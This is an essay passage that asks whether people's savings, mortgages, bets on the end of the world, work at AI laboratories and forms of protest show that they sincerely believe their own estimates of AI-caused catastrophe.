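A neglected pension also doesn't show which future a person expects. Retirement savings are useless if everyone is dead, but they may be nearly as useless if AI makes everyone rich. In the model, *s* is the chance that Nora's savings will matter to her. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of doom, a 35 percent chance of abundance for all and a 35 percent chance of something more familiar, she should save about 26 units, not 41. Huxiu quotes someone who finds it hard to imagine leaving money in an account until the age of 60, when the world will be so different. The Chinese writer who introduces the report has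 also heard that some young AI researchers in Silicon Valley have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer in a few years.

Other expectations can lead people to save more. Someone who thinks AI will take her job, but leave her alive, may want large savings. Someone who spends everything on preventing catastrophe will have no savings, whatever she thinks her chances are. Kokotajlo says he has less money every year.

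Decisions about children are even harder to interpret. Ruby, who thinks things will almost certainly go badly, recently became a father. This does not necessarily mean he doubts his own forecast. He may think that a short, happy life is better than none, or hope to improve the odds. Two people with the same p(doom) can make opposite choices because they disagree about what parents owe their children.

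Nora's thirty-year mortgage may be a sign that she believes her estimate, though it seemed to suggest the opposite. The bank gives her money now, and she has to repay it only if there is a future. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks pessimists should borrow as much as they can for this reason. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has never met one who claims to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the final years, and he sees this as a sign that they don't take their own view seriously.

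The savings model partly supports Caplan. Suppose half of Nora's 100 units are wages she will earn later. At a 30 percent chance of doom, she should spend about 59 units now, so she should borrow 9 against her future pay. At 99.5 percent, she should borrow almost all 50. Caplan's objection is therefore weak against moderate estimates and fairly strong against extreme ones. But it assumes that people want money mainly for their own pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares want above all for the world to survive, and neither expects a few years of luxury to make up for its end.

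### Bets on the end of the world

A bet might seem a more direct test of belief than a loan. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked Caplan to bet with him on whether AI would destroy the world before 2030. Caplan agreed and paid him $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are biological humans on the surface of the Earth on January 1, 2030. The optimist has to pay first because a pessimist who turned out to be right could never collect his winnings.

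Accepting Caplan's bet on the end of the world reveals very little about a pessimist's beliefs, although it looks like a costly act. Caplan (2017) saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, since at that rate his $100 would have doubled anyway. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. The comparison is fair because a borrower and a pessimist who takes the bet both receive money now and repay it only if the world survives, so the bet is worth taking only if it is cheaper than a loan.

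Yudkowsky warned readers not to make too much of his bet with Caplan, writing that it did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. One reader remarked that the trivial sum at stake with Caplan "doesn't seem like a costly bet."

One commenter described an older bet at much longer odds. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and would get back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survived. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky should accept only if he puts the chance of that outcome below 1 percent (10 ÷ 1,000). Accepting is consistent with his view that such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, though $1,000 is a small amount to risk.

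Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, has risked much more. In 2024, Vasco Grilo, who puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, gave PauseAI €10,000 on Colbourn's behalf. Colbourn owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, calculates that €10,000 in stocks would normally grow to about €12,000 over that time. Colbourn can expect to repay less than that only if he sees more than a 40 percent chance of never having to pay (0.6 × €20,000 = €12,000), and he put that chance at about 50 percent.

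Several commenters thought Colbourn had made a bad deal even if his forecast was right. One suggested he could have borrowed the money and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, and that his main motive was "putting my money where my mouth is". Another complained that when people bet for publicity, bets become a less reliable guide to what anyone thinks. But Colbourn could not repay his debt with publicity, so the bet is still decent evidence that he means what he says.

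Few others have followed him, partly because of practical problems. A pessimist gains from the bet only by spending the money before the catastrophe, but if he spends it, he may be unable to repay the optimist. A careful optimist would want the money locked away to guarantee repayment, which would leave the pessimist with no gain. A person who refuses such a bet may therefore believe in doom and refuse because of the terms.

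### People who build what they fear

Conduct looks strangest among people who give sizeable odds of catastrophe and keep building AI. Amodei, Musk and Hubinger all put the odds at 10 percent or more while running or working for AI companies. SmarterArticles reports that Hubinger, in the post that gave his figure, also admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than a thousand people signed within a week.

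Someone can sign that statement without thinking Anthropic's staff are insincere. The staff are more open to blame if they believe their own warnings, because otherwise building AI would be an ordinary business decision.

Their usual defense is that stopping alone wouldn't help. In July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond human understanding or control. It said that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down, and asked the American government to support work on tools that would let them all slow down together. The signers included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi collected some of their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI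 described a "deadly race" that no one is willing to quit on their own. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now half wishes it were harder.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if Nora's careful laboratory stays in the lead, and 35 percent if it shuts down and a careless rival takes over. She can believe the 30 percent estimate and still keep working there. But researchers at every laboratory can make the same argument about their rivals, and a good salary makes it easier to believe. A critic can test the argument by asking whether Nora would support an enforceable rule that slowed down every laboratory, including her own. If the race is her only reason for building AI, she should welcome the rule even if it made her shares worth less.

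Signing "Pacing the Frontier" was a small step in that direction. The letter asked for tools to slow development later, not for anyone to slow down now. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by signing, since both companies endorsed it and Amodei signed it too. By one count on the day of its release, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Zvi concludes that many people at these companies are "terrified". The signatures can't establish that, since the letter doesn't mention extinction and someone with a p(doom) of 2 percent could happily sign it. Soares complained that the letter was too mild, writing that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, "it'd be closed immediately."

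Builders may also believe the danger is real and think the prize is worth it. Suppose a woman of 40 expects to live another 40 years without advanced AI, and 1,000 years if AI goes well and cures aging. If she cares only about how long she can expect to live, she should want to build it whenever

*s* × 1,000 > 40,

which is true if the chance of survival is above 4 percent. Even at 95 percent doom, she can expect 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 years, which is more than 40. Her conduct would then fit an estimate close to Soares's, although he has devoted his life to stopping what she is doing.

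Few people would state their values so bluntly, but many share the hope behind them. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter promised to fight a permanent pause because he wants to eliminate "death and disease". Most people would object to the woman's reasoning because she is also risking eight billion other lives without permission. That is a reason to stop her, but not to doubt that she believes her estimate. Critics who ask how anyone could believe such an estimate and still build AI assume that the builders share their values.

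### Why believers don't attack the laboratories

Some critics go further and claim that people who believed a few companies were about to kill everyone would turn to violence. The people who give high estimates argue, write books and lobby governments instead, so these critics conclude that the estimates cannot be sincere.

This argument assumes that violence would be right if the danger were real, but a high p(doom) doesn't give anyone permission to kill. Nora can think there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and also think it is wrong to hurt a programmer because of it. Similarly, many people in the 1980s thought nuclear war was likely and never considered attacking a missile factory, and nobody supposed they were pretending to be worried.

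Violence also wouldn't work. Companies in several countries are building advanced AI, and they could replace any person or building they lost. An attack would turn the public against those who warn about AI and give governments a reason to treat them as a threat, even though most of their plans depend on persuading governments to act together. Believing that AI may cause a catastrophe gives a person no reason to do something she expects to make matters worse, so critics learn nothing about her estimate when she doesn't turn to violence.

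Soares doesn't oppose all use of force. According to Gioino, Soares can imagine supporting air strikes on data centers in Canada if people there had a real chance of creating superintelligence. He means strikes by a government, and compares them to American attacks on Iranian uranium plants. Even someone who rejects this proposal can see that it fits his estimate. He wants states to treat superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons, and he spends his time trying to persuade them.

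Peaceful protest is a fairer test of belief, and people inside the movement have raised it. On a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, Alistair asks why people who accept Yudkowsky's warnings aren't taking direct action, including civil disobedience, to pause AI development. Pho also sees a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures. Part of the explanation, according to UnHerd (2026), is that most people in AI safety have preferred to work with laboratories and governments, and have been cautious about campaigning because they want to be taken seriously. The group Stop AI has chosen civil disobedience instead, and says on its website that non-violent movements can succeed quickly when enough people cooperate.

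If Nora thinks Stop AI is right about this, she has little excuse for staying at home, since a march would take one Saturday. If she disagrees, she should be able to say what would work better and how much of her own time she spends on it.
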